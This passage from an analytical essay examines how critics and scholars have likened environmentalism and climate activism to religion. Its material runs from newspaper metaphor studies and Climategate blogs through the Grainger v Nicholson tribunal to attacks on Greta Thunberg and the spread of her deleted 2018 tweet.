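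Yale Climate Connections tentatively traces the claim that global warming in particular is a religion to January 2005, when Senator James Inhofe told the Senate that "man-induced global warming is an article of religious faith". Woods and colleagues found five articles in British newspapers that used religion metaphors for climate change before July 2004, and all five were critical.

### What a search for "religio" leaves out

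Woods and colleagues did not count how many articles about climate change each newspaper published in total. Newspapers were increasingly covering the subject in those years, so some of the rise in religion metaphors may reflect the extra coverage. Without those totals, the Mail's 25 articles also do not prove that its writers were more inclined to use religious language than the Guardian's.

The search also missed any article that called campaigners "zealots" or a "cult" without using a word that began with "religio". "Cult" appears four times among the sources that Woods and colleagues list as recurring, but their method could not measure how common the label was. The method may also have exaggerated the critics' share, because critics who call climate change a religion will probably use the word "religion", while advocates can warn of a "climate hell" without it.

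A longer list of words would find more articles but also more false matches. In *Detecting Religious Language in Climate Discourse*, Beijen, Pieterse and colleagues (2025) searched for religious language in more than 880,000 sentences from the websites of nine environmental groups, some secular and some religious. They compared a list of religious terms with the judgments of two AI language models. The list consistently flagged more sentences than the models. A list cannot distinguish an offering to a god from a "sacrifice" someone makes for a relationship. The models were not necessarily right, however, because scholars of religion disagree about whether vocabulary or context makes language religious. Woods and colleagues dealt with false matches by reading every article their search found, but this could not recover the articles the search had missed.

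### Believers, heretics and sinners

The pairs show which parts of the climate debate writers described in religious words. The largest groups, along with the small one for scientists, were:

| Target | Pairs | Most common religious words |
|---|---|---|
| Environmentalists | 71 | priests (9); believers, fundamentalists and zealots (7 each) |
| Environmentalism | 53 | religion (28) |
| Climate change | 52 | religion (26) |
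| Claims about climate change | 48 | faith (6) |
| Behavior that cuts emissions | 42 | sacrifice (7), indulgences (6) |
| Consequences of warming | 31 | apocalypse, doomsday and similar words (15) |
| Critics of climate claims | 28 | heretics (14) |
| Scientists | 5 | no word more than once |

Most often, writers used these words to present concern about the climate as irrational faith. Nigel Lawson, a former Conservative finance minister, opened a 2008 article in the Daily Mail with "Global warming is the new religion" and ended it by regretting a "new age of unreason". Another Mail writer said that global warming was not science. Other writers attacked the movement without dismissing the whole case for action. A columnist in the Independent compared environmentalism to "fanatical cults", but contrasted it with the "disinterested science" of the Stern report, the British government's 2006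 review of the economics of climate change.

Writers who called climate change a faith often added that the faithful would not tolerate dissent. A Telegraph writer said that anyone mildly skeptical about man-made warming would learn how a sixteenth-century heretic felt. To show intolerance, a critic would need cases of people who were punished for disagreeing, not just people who lost an argument. A Times columnist offered the case of a group of scientists who had demanded changes to *The Great Global Warming Swindle*, a contrarian television documentary, before it went on sale as a DVD. He called them "high priests in white coats" who were condemning heretics. But the scientists had a good reason to ask for corrections if the film contained errors, and calling them priests doesn't settle whether it did.

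Yale Climate Connections attributes the appeal of the heretic comparison to Western religious history, which honors dissenters who stood against a powerful majority and turned out to be right, from Daniel in Babylon to Martin Luther. If climate science is a church, broad agreement among scientists looks suspicious. Conservative writers accordingly compared climate science most often with the Roman Catholic Church in the time of Luther and Galileo. They tended to call it a "cult" after a snowstorm or cold snap, which they took as new counterevidence that believers would refuse to accept. The comparison with Galileo works only in hindsight, because people have forgotten most of the dissenters who were wrong.

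Writers also mocked environmentalists with the language of sin and atonement. One Telegraph writer summed up the climate message as a story in which industrial man has sinned and can atone by "donning the holy garment of renewables". Others compared carbon offsets, payments meant to cancel out a buyer's emissions by funding projects such as tree planting, to the indulgences that the medieval Church sold to reduce the punishment for sins. The American columnist Charles Krauthammer used the comparison in 2007 to criticize wealthy guests at the Academy Awards, who in his view were buying pardons without cutting their emissions.

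The environmental writer Mark Lynas reported the same criticism of offsets in the Guardian that year. It raises the practical question of whether the payment reduces emissions or just makes the buyer feel better. Someone may ask this because they want emissions to fall. Woods and colleagues argue that the religion metaphor lets writers dismiss climate change without discussing the evidence. Their argument applies better to Lawson's opening line than to the attack on offsets. They also acknowledge that the jokes about piety may appeal to people because environmentalists sometimes come across as pious.

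A few writers used religious comparisons to support climate action. Johann Hari wrote in the Independent that the deniers were the ones clinging to myths and siding with the "fossil fuel Vatican". The novelist Philip Pullman accepted the word "prophets" for people who warn about warming, and pointed out that the Old Testament prophets were unpopular too. In the Times, Gerard Baker borrowed Pascal's wager, the argument that an agnostic should choose belief in God because wrongly rejecting God would be far worse than wrongly believing. Baker was unsure about global warming but thought that ignoring a real danger would be much worse than heeding a false one. His argument depends on the cost of heeding the warning, which opponents of climate policy disputed.

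### Bloggers and the hacked emails of 2009

In November 2009 someone published the "Climategate" emails, more than 1,000 messages sent to or from scientists at the University of East Anglia's Climatic Research Unit. Bloggers focused on a few messages, including some in which scientists called a way of adjusting data a "trick". Mathematicians commonly use that word for a clever method. Many bloggers said the affair proved that global warming was a fraud. In April 2010 an independent panel led by Lord Oxburgh cleared the unit of scientific dishonesty.

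For *‘Climategate’* (2010), the linguist Brigitte Nerlich collected 921 blog posts that used the word "climategate" between November 18 and December 18, 2009, and studied 97 passages with religion metaphors. These passages came from at most about a tenth of the posts. Her sample leaned heavily to the right, partly because people who defended the scientists tended to avoid the word "climategate". The database she used also left out some of the most influential contrarian blogs, such as Watts Up With That, which broke the story.

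The bloggers called scientists "false priests" and "zealots", their theories "dogma" and their predictions "prophecies". British newspaper writers had rarely aimed such words directly at scientists, doing so in only 5 of the 453 pairs. Nerlich argues that contrarians were now describing scientists the way they had long described environmentalists. Her study cannot measure the size of that change, because a search for a scandal about scientists will turn up attacks on them.

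The same bloggers who called climate science a religion also demanded better science, with more evidence and open data. Nerlich calls this paradoxical because the bloggers did not apply the standards of science to their own claims. One blogger wrote that no amount of evidence would "dent the cult's belief". Yet many bloggers treated a handful of casual emails as conclusive proof of fraud and dismissed decades of research by hundreds of scientists, including several lines of evidence unrelated to the data in the emails. They also treated it as obvious that any warming was natural, without testing that belief.

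Nerlich sees another paradox in how the bloggers treated certainty. Contrarians had long said that the science was too uncertain to justify action, and now some complained that scientists were too certain. They called the consensus fake, but also so strong that it must be an orthodoxy. Either complaint could serve as a reason to do nothing. But a critic can consistently argue, as Crichton did in 2003, that the evidence is weak and that scientists overstate it. The bloggers' double standard for evidence is a better reason to criticize them than their complaints about certainty.

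Some bloggers contradicted themselves by accusing scientists of both faith and fraud. One wrote that claims about the climate were "fraudulently fabricated and perpetrated by the priests and believers" of a "faith system".

Soon afterward, critics found that scientists had exaggerated how quickly the Himalayan glaciers would melt, and the scientists involved accepted the mistake. Nerlich cites this as evidence against the religion charge. The scientists' response is the kind of behavior that Crichton said environmentalists lacked, though one correction does not prove that climate scientists always admit their errors. Nerlich also warns scientists to be careful with the word "believe", which can mean either trusting good evidence or having religious faith. Pollsters add to the confusion when they ask people whether they "believe in" global warming.

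### Other countries and the advocates' own metaphors

Later studies found religion metaphors in several countries, but writers used them for different purposes. *Metaphors in Guardian Online and Mail Online opinion-page content on climate change* (Atanasova and Koteyko, 2017) compared two British news sites. Mail Online writers used religion metaphors to play down the urgency of climate change and to describe people who had moved from belief to skepticism. Guardian Online writers preferred war metaphors to stress urgency and to describe climate politics.

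The French have distrusted religious references in public language since the Revolution, but Augé (2024), in *Are religion metaphors anti‑revolutionary?*, found that religion metaphors were still the most common kind of metaphor in climate-skeptic articles in *Valeurs Actuelles*, an extreme-right newspaper. Its writers likened environmentalism to Islam in particular. Augé argues that they could do so because they did not think of Islam as a religion in the usual sense. In Britain, Lawson similarly likened environmentalists to Islamic fundamentalists in 2006. These insults depend on hostility to Islam, so an audience without that hostility may not take them as intended.

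*Otherisation through metaphors* (Augé and Rondiat, 2026) examined 626 Belgian newspaper articles from 2006 to 2024 and found that journalists used religion metaphors to discredit "dogmatic" ecology and promote a "pragmatic" kind. Crichton made a similar distinction when he said that the world needed an environmental movement, but not a religious one. Outright climate denial is limited in the Belgian press because mainstream parties and media shut out extremist views, an arrangement known as the *cordon sanitaire*. Counting religion metaphors is therefore a poor way to estimate how many writers reject climate science.

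Advocates in North America use religious language too. *‘Climate cults’ and ‘climate sins’* (Grogan and Stickles, 2025) found that liberals and conservatives in the United States and Canada use different religious metaphors. Liberals use them to present climate change as a real problem, while conservatives use them to present it as a fraudulent secular religion. According to *The hidden power of climate metaphors*, a University of British Columbia profile of Kimberly Grogan, conservatives write of a "climate cult", a "climate prophet" or prosperity sacrificed "on the altar of climate change", while liberals speak of "sin" and "hell".

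"Cult" describes the people who give the warning, whereas someone who says that the world is on a highway to climate hell is predicting terrible heat and damage. Still, Grogan thinks that liberals who use such words sometimes reinforce the comparison with religion that they want to challenge. That is plausible, since a critic looking for signs of religion could quote them. Grogan's point also complicates the distinction that Beijen and colleagues draw between religious labels that outsiders impose, such as "the cult of Greta Thunberg", and religious language that activists choose themselves.

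### Whether the language changes minds

Word counts do not measure persuasion. Woods and colleagues studied articles, not readers. They expected religion metaphors to affect readers substantially, because religion powerfully influences how people think and feel, but they called for research into how convincing different groups find the metaphor. Yale Climate Connections, also relying on a reading of the texts, suggests that the language mainly strengthens the views of the people who use it, by giving them a reason to discount the scientific consensus.

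Opinion polls from the time of the hacked emails cannot show whether religious language, such as the word "priest", affected belief in climate change. Nerlich cites an Ipsos MORI poll in which the share of British adults who thought climate change was "definitely" a reality fell from 44 to 31 percent in a year. But a Cardiff University survey from September and November 2009 found a similar trend, which suggests that the decline began before the emails appeared. Nerlich also mentions worries about the cost of cutting emissions. The polls do not separate the effect of the emails from that of the economy.

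Two other British polls, both cited by Woods and colleagues, show how easily such figures can be misread. In a *Times* poll published days before the emails came out, 41 percent agreed that climate change was "now established as largely manmade". In a YouGov poll that December, only 21 percent said human activity was mainly responsible for warming. The pollsters had asked different questions, so the drop is not good evidence that the scandal halved belief in a human cause. The share who thought warming was happening at all was higher in the later poll, at 91 percent compared with 83.

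In *The New Civil Religion*, Veldman argues that religious language on conservative broadcasts erodes American support for climate action. Veldman is writing about a civil religion that unites the political right, so the argument, even if it is correct, would not show that calling environmentalists religious has the same effect.

Experiments can separate the effect of wording from that of events. *The climate battle in America* tested a war metaphor for climate change on 63 liberals and 63 conservatives. The metaphor made both groups more fearful, Republicans especially, but did not make them angry. This is evidence that a metaphor can affect how people feel about the climate. It is only weak evidence about the effect of calling environmentalism a religion, which is meant to make people distrust those who warn of the danger rather than fear the danger.

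A direct test of whether this language changes opinions would give randomly chosen readers the same article with or without words such as "cult" and "high priest", then measure their trust in scientists and support for a specific policy. It would need to report results separately for readers who already distrusted climate scientists and those who were undecided. The first group might enjoy the insult without changing their opinions, while even a small shift among the undecided could matter in a close vote.

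## Environmentalism as an actual belief system: religion scholars and a British tribunal

Several scholars, including some who admire environmentalism, have argued that it is a religion or at least serves some of the functions of one. They make a stronger case than the newspaper columnists did, because they define religion and then look for it in the movement's history and habits. Some conservative Christians also call environmentalism a religion in the literal sense, and warn against it as a rival faith. In 2009 a British judge had to decide whether the law could protect a belief about climate change in the same way as a religious belief.

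### Sacred places and daily duties

The historian Thomas Dunlap published *Faith in Nature*, a sympathetic book on environmentalism as a religion, in 2004. Dunlap (2006), in *Environmentalism, a Secular Faith*, uses the psychologist William James's definition of religion, which does not require a god: the belief that the world has an unseen order and that our highest good lies in living in harmony with it. Dunlap points out that environmentalists tell people what car to drive, what grass to plant and what diapers to put on a baby, as well as how to vote. They revere certain books, such as *A Sand County Almanac*, in which Aldo Leopold judges human actions by their effect on the whole community of living things. Some have their ashes scattered in wilderness areas so that their bodies rejoin the cycle of life.

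Dunlap thinks environmentalists would do better if they admitted that they hold a faith. Ecologists can say which species are dying out and what would save them, but not why anyone should want to. Activists who rely on science alone therefore struggle to explain why wilderness matters, and one collection of papers offered some thirty justifications for it. Dunlap does not dispute the ecologists' findings, but he thinks people also need values to decide what to do about them.

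Robert Nelson, an economist who spent 18 years at the US Department of the Interior, was more critical. In *Environmental Religion* (2004), he called environmentalism a religion in the same sense as Marxism. In *Rethinking Church and State* (2011), he relied on the sociologist Émile Durkheim, who defined religion as a system of beliefs and practices about sacred things that unites its followers in a moral community. Nelson argued that environmentalists treat wild nature as sacred and industry as a corruption of it. His best example is David Brower, who ran the Sierra Club from 1952 to 1969 and said, "I hate all dams, large and small." Someone who only weighed costs and benefits would judge each dam separately.

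Nelson (2010), in *The New Holy Wars*, traced environmentalism to Calvinism, the strict Protestant tradition that stresses human sinfulness. A summary by the Independent Institute, a think tank where Nelson was a senior fellow, lists John Muir, Rachel Carson, Brower and others who grew up in the Presbyterian church or one of its offshoots. This is suggestive, but we would also need to know how many other Americans had the same upbringing. Nelson also traced free-market libertarianism to Calvinism, so a Calvinist background cannot explain why someone chose environmentalism over libertarianism.

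Nelson sometimes added religious imagery to environmentalists' political complaints. When the Wilderness Society wrote in a fundraising letter that oil companies were sacrificing "priceless resources for profits", he wrote that in the group's view the money changers had invaded the temple again.

Nelson made the same charge against his own profession. He argued that economists treat growth as salvation and use "efficient" and "inefficient" as substitutes for good and evil, and he wrote that living without some form of religion is "virtually impossible". His account is therefore more even-handed than Crichton's, but less useful to opponents of environmental rules. They cannot cite him to show that a cost-benefit analysis is rational and an environmentalist's objection is faith, because he thought both rested on faith.

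In *Dark Green Religion*, the religion scholar Bron Taylor (2009) studied people who fit the description more closely, including radical activists, surfers and people who hold scientific accounts of nature sacred. In ordinary "green religion", believers look after the environment out of duty to God or their tradition, while in "dark green religion" nature itself is sacred. The Rewilding Institute's *Book Review of Dark Green Religion, by Bron Taylor* explains that two of Taylor's four types of dark green religion, naturalistic animism and Gaian naturalism, involve no spirits. It adds that dark green believers use ecology to guide how they treat other species, so their faith gives them a reason to consult scientists.

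Taylor's work is mainly descriptive, although Chapple (2011), reviewing *Dark Green Religion*, read it as an attempt to set out a new religious tradition. Taylor chose his groups because they hold nature sacred, so they cannot show how common that attitude is among people who worry about global warming.

The journalist Joel Garreau applied the idea to climate policy in *Environmentalism as Religion* (2010), which describes a movement with saints, sins, heretics and rituals, and calls its stricter forms "carbon Calvinism". But he also calls the evidence for global warming "overwhelming" and says that describing environmentalism as a religion does not imply that warming is unreal. He thinks conservatives like the label because they assume that nobody can reason their way to faith, and so conclude that if environmentalism is a faith, it must be irrational and they can ignore it. Nelson cited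 Garreau as saying that environmentalism is literally a religion, but Garreau claims only that it is taking on "the social form of a religion" and meeting some of the same needs.

Nelson came closest of the four to criticizing the science. He argued that ecology contains an implicit creation story, and that secular religions often present their beliefs as science. Yet he accepted that calling environmentalism a religion is little help in judging its merits, and that people can want cleaner air or less cancer for nonreligious reasons.

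Nelson's main conclusion was that the First Amendment, which bars the US government from establishing a religion, should apply to environmentalism. In *Dreaming of a green Christmas*, Nelson (2012) asked why public schools may teach "the religion of Earth Day" when they may not promote Judaism or Protestantism. He conceded that courts had rarely accepted such arguments. In 1987 a federal judge in Alabama banned some textbooks for promoting the religion of "secular humanism", but an appeals court soon overturned the ruling. Nelson's argument would also apply to economics lessons, since he considered economics a religion.

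### Christians who see a rival faith

Crichton used "religion" to mean belief that does not change in response to facts. Religious critics of environmentalism have less reason to treat faith as a defect, and they object that environmentalists revere the wrong thing.

This complaint is older than the dispute over climate policy. In 1967 the historian Lynn White blamed the ecological crisis on Christianity for teaching that God wanted people to exploit nature. Garreau recounts the replies. The theologian Richard John Neuhaus argued in 1971 that human rights depend on the Christian understanding of humanity's place in nature, so rejecting that understanding would endanger them. *Christianity Today* supported cleaning up pollution, but not "by polluting men's souls with a revived paganism".

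In 2010 the Cornwall Alliance, a network of conservative Christians that opposes climate policy, released *Resisting the Green Dragon*, a video series that presents environmentalism as a false religion Christians have a duty to resist. The Alliance's 2009 declaration on global warming said that God had designed the earth's climate and ecosystems to be robust and self-correcting. The Alliance also made scientific arguments, but here it drew a conclusion about the physical world from theology, which is what critics accuse environmentalists of doing.

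The religion scholar Robin Veldman did fieldwork among evangelicals in Georgia for *The Gospel of Climate Skepticism* (2019). Veldman found that expecting the world to end soon did little to explain evangelicals' attitudes to climate change, contrary to a common theory. Many of the people Veldman studied doubted that humans were changing the climate. They felt that secular Americans were pushing Christianity aside, and they associated environmentalists with that threat. Some thought that fearing a man-made catastrophe meant doubting God's control over the earth.

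People who think this way may be sincere when they call environmentalism a religion, and not trying to protect an industry. But a Christian can reject nature worship and still accept the physics of global warming, as religious supporters of climate action do. In a 2008 Barna Group survey that Garreau cites, 90 percent of evangelicals wanted Christians to take a more active role in caring for creation, although evangelicals were also more skeptical of global warming than other Americans.

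Religious writers have also used secular descriptions of environmentalism as evidence against it. In *Radical Environmentalism* (2010), a First Things blogger welcomed "Green Guilt", an essay in which Stephen Asma compares leaving the lights on to a sin. But Asma was describing how people feel, and someone who has studied the evidence carefully can also feel guilty about wasting electricity.

### Grainger v Nicholson

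Tim Nicholson was head of sustainability at the British property company Grainger until July 2008, when it dismissed him, citing redundancy, according to Thompsons Solicitors' *Grainger plc and ors v Nicholson*. Nicholson claimed the company had discriminated against him because of his beliefs about climate change. British regulations from 2003 prohibited employers from treating workers less favorably because of "any religious or philosophical belief". An employment judge let the claim proceed in March 2009, and Grainger appealed.

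Crealectics' *The Need to Mitigate Climate Change Can Be A Legally Protected* (2021) reprints the appeal judgment by Mr Justice Burton. In his witness statement, Nicholson said he no longer flew, had renovated his home to make it greener, ate less meat, and feared for the future of the human race. Burton asked Nicholson's lawyer, Dinah Rose, to define the belief. She said Nicholson believed that humanity is heading towards catastrophic climate change, and that everyone therefore has a moral duty to live in a way that limits or avoids it, for the sake of future generations, and to persuade others to do the same.

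Grainger's lawyer, John Bowers, argued that the regulations should cover only beliefs that form part of a wider system, and exclude political beliefs and beliefs based on science. He cited Bertrand Russell's description of philosophy as something between theology and science. Rose relied on European human rights cases, which had treated pacifism as a belief worth protecting even though it does not explain the whole of life. She added that someone who foresaw an economic catastrophe and felt a moral duty because of it could qualify too.

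Burton drew five requirements from earlier cases:

- The person must genuinely hold the belief.
- It must be a belief, and not an opinion or viewpoint based on the information currently available.
- It must concern a weighty and substantial aspect of human life and behavior.
- It must have a certain level of cogency, seriousness, cohesion and importance.
- It must be worthy of respect in a democratic society, compatible with human dignity, and not in conflict with other people's fundamental rights.

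On November 3, 2009, Burton dismissed Grainger's appeal. He said that a protected belief needed a status or cogency similar to that of a religious belief, but did not have to be a complete system of thought. Supporting a political party would not qualify, but believing in Marxism or free-market capitalism might. A belief could also be based on science, and he gave Darwinism as an example.

Burton's ruling was narrower than some headlines suggested. *Tribunal accepts environmentalism as a 'belief'* (Hempstead, 2009) had reported the first judge's decision. Burton held that the first judge could find only that Nicholson's belief was capable of protection. Nicholson still had to answer questions about whether he sincerely held the belief and produce evidence that Grainger had dismissed him because of it. The two sides settled in 2010, so no tribunal decided either point.

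Nicholson could meet the requirement that a belief be more than an opinion based on current information and still respond to new facts, so the requirement does not support Crichton as much as it might seem to. The requirement came from the case of a magistrate who did not want to decide on adoptions by same-sex couples. He found the evidence in their favor unconvincing but accepted that further research might change his mind, and the tribunal found that he had no philosophical objection. Nicholson's belief, as Rose defined it, combined a prediction with a moral duty. If scientists discovered that warming was harmless, he could abandon the prediction and start flying again while still believing that he had duties to future generations.

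A belief does not have to be true to meet the five requirements. Bowers warned that if the law protected Nicholson, it would also have to protect a man who denied that humans were changing the climate and drove a gas-guzzling car to show it. Burton said this did not follow automatically, but that such a man might be able to establish his own philosophical belief. The law could therefore protect both men, even though their beliefs about the climate contradict each other. The Employment Appeal Tribunal's *Forstater v CGD Europe and others judgment* (2022) applied Burton's test to a woman's gender-critical beliefs and also stressed that the tribunal was taking no view on the merits.

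Lawyers still worried about how people would understand the ruling. *The Grainger case* (2010), a commentary on the barrister-run UK Human Rights Blog, warned that treating conclusions from evidence as "beliefs" could reduce them to the level of fantasy. It suggested that this might weaken the case of teachers trying to keep creationism out of biology lessons. But the regulations dealt with how employers treat workers, so a school can employ a creationist fairly and still teach only evolution in biology lessons. The risk is that people who hear that a court has called climate change a "belief" will think it ruled on the science.

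### Whether believers can change their minds

The scholars give good evidence that environmentalism meets religious needs for some committed activists, but no evidence that warnings about the climate are false. It is harder to judge whether the activists reason badly. In 1995 the historian William Cronon called wilderness a "profoundly human construct" and suggested that environmentalists might be paying it too much attention. Dunlap reports that critics accused Cronon of denying that the outside world was real, which a fair reading of his work did not support. Dunlap thinks the faithful saw wilderness as something to experience, not to analyze. But two of the rebuttals appeared in an academic journal, which is a normal place for scholars to argue.

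Environmentalists have also had arguments with one another that required evidence. Dunlap describes long disputes over whether cotton shirts, which need ironing, use more energy than synthetic ones, and whether cloth diapers are better than disposables. He jokes that the disputes had the zeal of a medieval debate about angels, but they also relied on numbers, so new figures could have changed the answer.

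Garreau asks whether people whose whole way of life depends on environmentalism could accept nuclear power, or a plan to cool the planet by spraying sulfuric acid into the upper atmosphere. He put the question to James Lovelock, the British chemist whose Gaia hypothesis holds that the earth behaves like a single living system. Lovelock agreed that environmentalism was becoming a faith, but said that religious greens could be led. He said that hardly anyone in Britain had supported nuclear power about five years earlier, but that most people now did, partly because of his lobbying. Garreau notes that this is Lovelock's own account, and that it concerns the British public, not committed greens. If some greens changed their minds because a man they saw as a prophet told them to, they were still relying on authority.

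This evidence gives some support to the claim that believers reason badly, but it comes from disputes over wilderness and which remedies to accept. It is a reason to look closely at an activist's objections to nuclear power, but gives little reason to doubt the temperature record, which scientists compiled from measurements that people outside the movement can check.

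## Greta Thunberg and Extinction Rebellion

In 2019 opponents of climate activism began to make the religion charge against particular people, where Crichton had accused the whole movement of believing without evidence. Greta Thunberg, a Swedish schoolgirl, had begun skipping classes in August 2018 to protest outside her country's parliament, and students in many other countries followed her example. Roger Hallam and other experienced activists had founded Extinction Rebellion in Britain in May 2018, and in April 2019 its members blocked roads and bridges in central London. Critics used the cult label more often now that Thunberg was famous and Extinction Rebellion was asking its supporters to get arrested.

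### The critics' articles

During the London protests, the British online magazine Spiked published *Extinction Rebellion*, in which Williams (2019) called the protest group a "new millenarian cult". Millenarian movements expect a sudden and total transformation of the world. Williams compared the group's die-ins, in which protesters lie down as if dead, to Jonestown, the settlement in Guyana where more than 900 people died in 1978. Three days later, Spiked's editor, Brendan O'Neill, published "The Cult of Greta Thunberg", in which he called her a "millenarian weirdo" (quoted in The Outline's *Why do so many old dudes hate Greta Thunberg*). In *Greta Thunberg*, another Spiked writer, Fitzpatrick (2019), regretted O'Neill's remarks about her appearance because they distracted readers from what Fitzpatrick considered an important criticism, that she was spreading fear of imminent catastrophe.

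The most careful version was Baker's (2019) *St. Greta Spreads the Climate Gospel*, in the Wall Street Journal. Baker called the case for man-made climate change "highly compelling" and Thunberg sincere and talented, but he saw "a growing fanaticism" among activists that reminded him of extreme cults. He argued that people who believe extinction is only decades away stop weighing economic growth against the damage it does. Growth also helps pay for remedies. China's boom released enormous amounts of carbon, but it also produced some of the most important technology for dealing with climate change. This is a serious policy argument that doesn't depend on the comparison with religion, since an economist who exaggerated the danger would distort decisions in the same way.

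Critics also pointed to public confessions of guilt. The Federalist's *Climate Worship Is Nothing More Than Rebranded Paganism* (2019) described a liberal seminary that encouraged students to confess their sins to potted plants, and 250 people in Switzerland who dressed in black to mourn a dying glacier. Williams mentioned a former archbishop of Canterbury who had confessed to loving "progress more than the planet". But seminarians and archbishops are already religious, so their confessions show that some Christians have brought the climate into their worship and are weak evidence about secular activists. The glacier's mourners are a better example, although a funeral for a glacier may also be a way to attract press coverage.

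The critics' third complaint was that activists would not tolerate disagreement. Williams noted that Extinction Rebellion wanted citizens' juries to debate the climate emergency, even though the group regarded the debate as over. Baker feared that a nearly universal doctrine would shut out arguments about practical policy. But a jury can accept that the world is warming and still argue about what to do, so the demand is weak evidence of intolerance. Neither writer gave an example of the group punishing a member who disagreed. The Spectator Australia's *No sacred cows* had even weaker evidence when it called the movement "a religious cult", partly because some protesters' eyes seemed to burn like those of evangelicals.

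### How the label spread in Finland

Similar language soon appeared in other countries. Kyyrö, Äystö and Hjelm (2023), in *The Cult of Greta Thunberg*, studied its use in Finland from 2019 to autumn 2022. They searched newspaper columns, party newspapers and party think tanks' publications for texts that contained both a climate term ("climate", "Thunberg" or "Extinction Rebellion") and a religious one ("religion", "religious", "prophet" or "cult"). They read the matches and kept those that likened climate activism to religion. With a few news stories found outside the search, this gave them 19 texts, 13 of them from 2019. They also looked at a far-right forum thread with more than 4,200 messages.

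The language came from three parties on the right, especially the populist Finns Party, and from conservative columnists. It surged after Thunberg's speech to the United Nations in September 2019, and again in 2021 when Riikka Purra was campaigning to lead the Finns Party. Kyyrö and colleagues found none of it in party platforms or parliamentary speeches. They suggest politicians may have considered it unsuitable for formal occasions.

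They sorted the comparisons into two groups. In the first, writers likened activists to modern cults. In a pamphlet for the Finns Party's think tank, Marko Meretvuo named the People's Temple, Heaven's Gate, the Branch Davidians and Aum Shinrikyo, all notorious for violent deaths. Meretvuo wrote that the climate movement, like a cult, indoctrinated children and treated laypeople such as Thunberg, the "prophetic child", as authorities. The columnist Lasse Lehtinen likened young activists to child soldiers and wrote that sect leaders had always used adolescents.

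Writers in the second group compared activism to premodern religion. One compared Thunberg to Joan of Arc. The Finns Party's news site quoted the British historian David Starkey, who compared her following to the cults of medieval child saints. Lehtinen compared accepted views on the climate to the Catholic Church's treatment of Galileo.

These articles describe Thunberg in conflicting ways, as a prophet or cult leader who commands followers and as a frightened child exploited by adults. To support the cult label, a critic would have to choose one account and either show followers obeying her or identify the adults and what they did. The writers whom Kyyrö and colleagues quote do neither.

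Kyyrö and colleagues explain how such comparisons can still damage activists' legitimacy, which they define as general social acceptance. In Finland the Lutheran church sets the standard for acceptable religion, because it treats faith as a private matter and stays out of economic policy. Cults and medieval Catholicism are foreign to most Finns and have a bad reputation. A writer who compares activists to either makes them look irrational without having to discuss emissions. Purra, for example, said that a "climate religion" was replacing fading faiths and that people were stirring up fear and guilt in the young, while the party's site promised "rationality and realism". Kyyrö and colleagues conclude that the label lets critics bypass the scientific consensus by attacking the activists' style of politics. They believe critics really object to the activists' challenge to capitalism.

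This convincingly explains how the comparison works in the texts, but it explains the writers' motives less well, since 19 texts chosen for containing the label cannot show why people used it. Kyyrö and colleagues also describe the critics as "all older right-wing men", but Purra is a woman, and so is Madeline Grant, whose Telegraph column they quote for its description of Thunberg as a "child-prophet". Some critics also had a policy in mind. The Finns Party's site said the party wanted lower emissions, as the other parties did, but did not want to scold people for driving or for what they ate.

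### Thunberg's appeal to the scientists

Thunberg usually answered by directing people to the research. In *Testimony of Greta Thunberg*, Thunberg (2019) submitted the IPCC's 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming to a US House of Representatives hearing in place of prepared remarks. "I don't want you to listen to me," she wrote. Eos reported that she told the hearing these were not her opinions and said, "This is science." Five days later, at the United Nations, she accused world leaders of stealing her childhood and cited the IPCC's figures. For a 67 percent chance of keeping warming below 1.5°C, the world could emit 420 billion tons of carbon dioxide from the start of 2018, and she said that less than 350 billion of that remained.

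Thunberg cited a public document that anyone could check, whereas a cult leader wants followers to depend on the leader. Some of the religious language came from admirers such as O'Toole, who called her "part hellfire preacher, part prophet" in *Greta Thunberg is a prophet, preacher, rulebreaker, avenging angel*. The Conversation's *The dangers of depicting Greta Thunberg as a prophet* warned that such praise gave her opponents a way to attack her, because David Koresh of the Branch Davidians and Jim Jones of Jonestown had called themselves prophets.

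Baker had anticipated the appeal to science. He wrote that most believers in climate change understood the greenhouse effect about as well as a medieval villager understood transubstantiation, the Catholic doctrine that bread and wine become the body and blood of Christ. That may be true, but people rely on others' judgment about most subjects, as Sandalow said in his reply to Crichton.

The journalist Tom Chivers, writing in UnHerd (2019), objected to the genetic fallacy in the critics' articles. "You can't psychoanalyse your way to the truth," he wrote. He granted that some activism overlaps with religion in its guilt, abstinence and unwavering conviction, and that people on the left accept climate warnings more easily because they already favor the remedies. He thought the label appealed to people because few can discuss how greenhouse gases absorb radiation, but anyone can argue about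 whether a group looks like a cult. Chivers had come across the same label while writing a book about people who fear superintelligent AI.

He also accepted that Thunberg's fervor would be a reason for doubt if nobody else were giving the warning, but he argued that her fervor mattered little because climate scientists were saying largely the same things. Activists sometimes went further than the scientists, and this defense does not cover those claims.

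### The five-year post

The overstatement that critics have most often held against Thunberg dates from before she was famous. In January 2018 James Anderson, a Harvard chemist known for showing that chlorofluorocarbons were damaging the ozone layer, lectured at the University of Chicago. McMahon reported the lecture for Forbes in *We Have Five Years To Save Ourselves From Climate Change*. According to McMahon, Anderson said that recovery would require a transformation of industry like that of World War II within five years. He put the chance that any permanent Arctic ice would survive past 2022 at "essentially zero" and warned of a large and irreversible rise in sea level. Apart from the words "save ourselves" in the headline, nothing in the article suggested human extinction.

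The next month a small left-wing news site called Grit Post rewrote the story under a headline containing the words "Humans Will Go Extinct if We Don't Fix Climate Change by 2023". On June 21, 2018, Thunberg shared the article on Twitter, writing that a top climate scientist was warning that climate change would "wipe out all of humanity" unless people stopped using fossil fuels over the next five years. *Social media posts distort 2018 Greta Thunberg tweet* (O'Rourke, 2023) found that she had copied this sentence word for word from Grit Post. She was 15, and EDMO BELUX notes that her school strike was still two months away. She passed on the rewritten story without checking it against the original report.

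An archived copy shows that the post was still online on March 7, 2023. By March 11 it had been deleted, and Young had reported the deletion in *Greta Thunberg deletes 2018 tweet saying world will end in 2023* for The Post Millennial, a conservative Canadian site. The headline ended with "after world does not end", and Charlie Kirk, founder of the conservative group Turning Point USA, called it one of the best headlines of the year. Brigitte Gabriel, founder of ACT for America, wrote that the post exposed Thunberg as a fraud. Snopes, which collected these reactions, asked Thunberg for comment and got no reply, so her reason for deleting the post is not publicly known.

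On June 21, the post's fifth anniversary, Donald Trump Jr. shared an image that gave that day as Thunberg's date for the "beginning of the end of the world". The image got more than 99,000 likes, according to FactCheck.org's *Viral Posts Distort Greta Thunberg Tweet Warning About Climate Change* (2023). The screenshot went viral again in March 2024. In September 2026, Issues & Insights' AI editorial *The Doomsday Cult Finds Its Latest Boogeyman* (2026) printed the sentence as Thunberg's own words and didn't mention the scientist.

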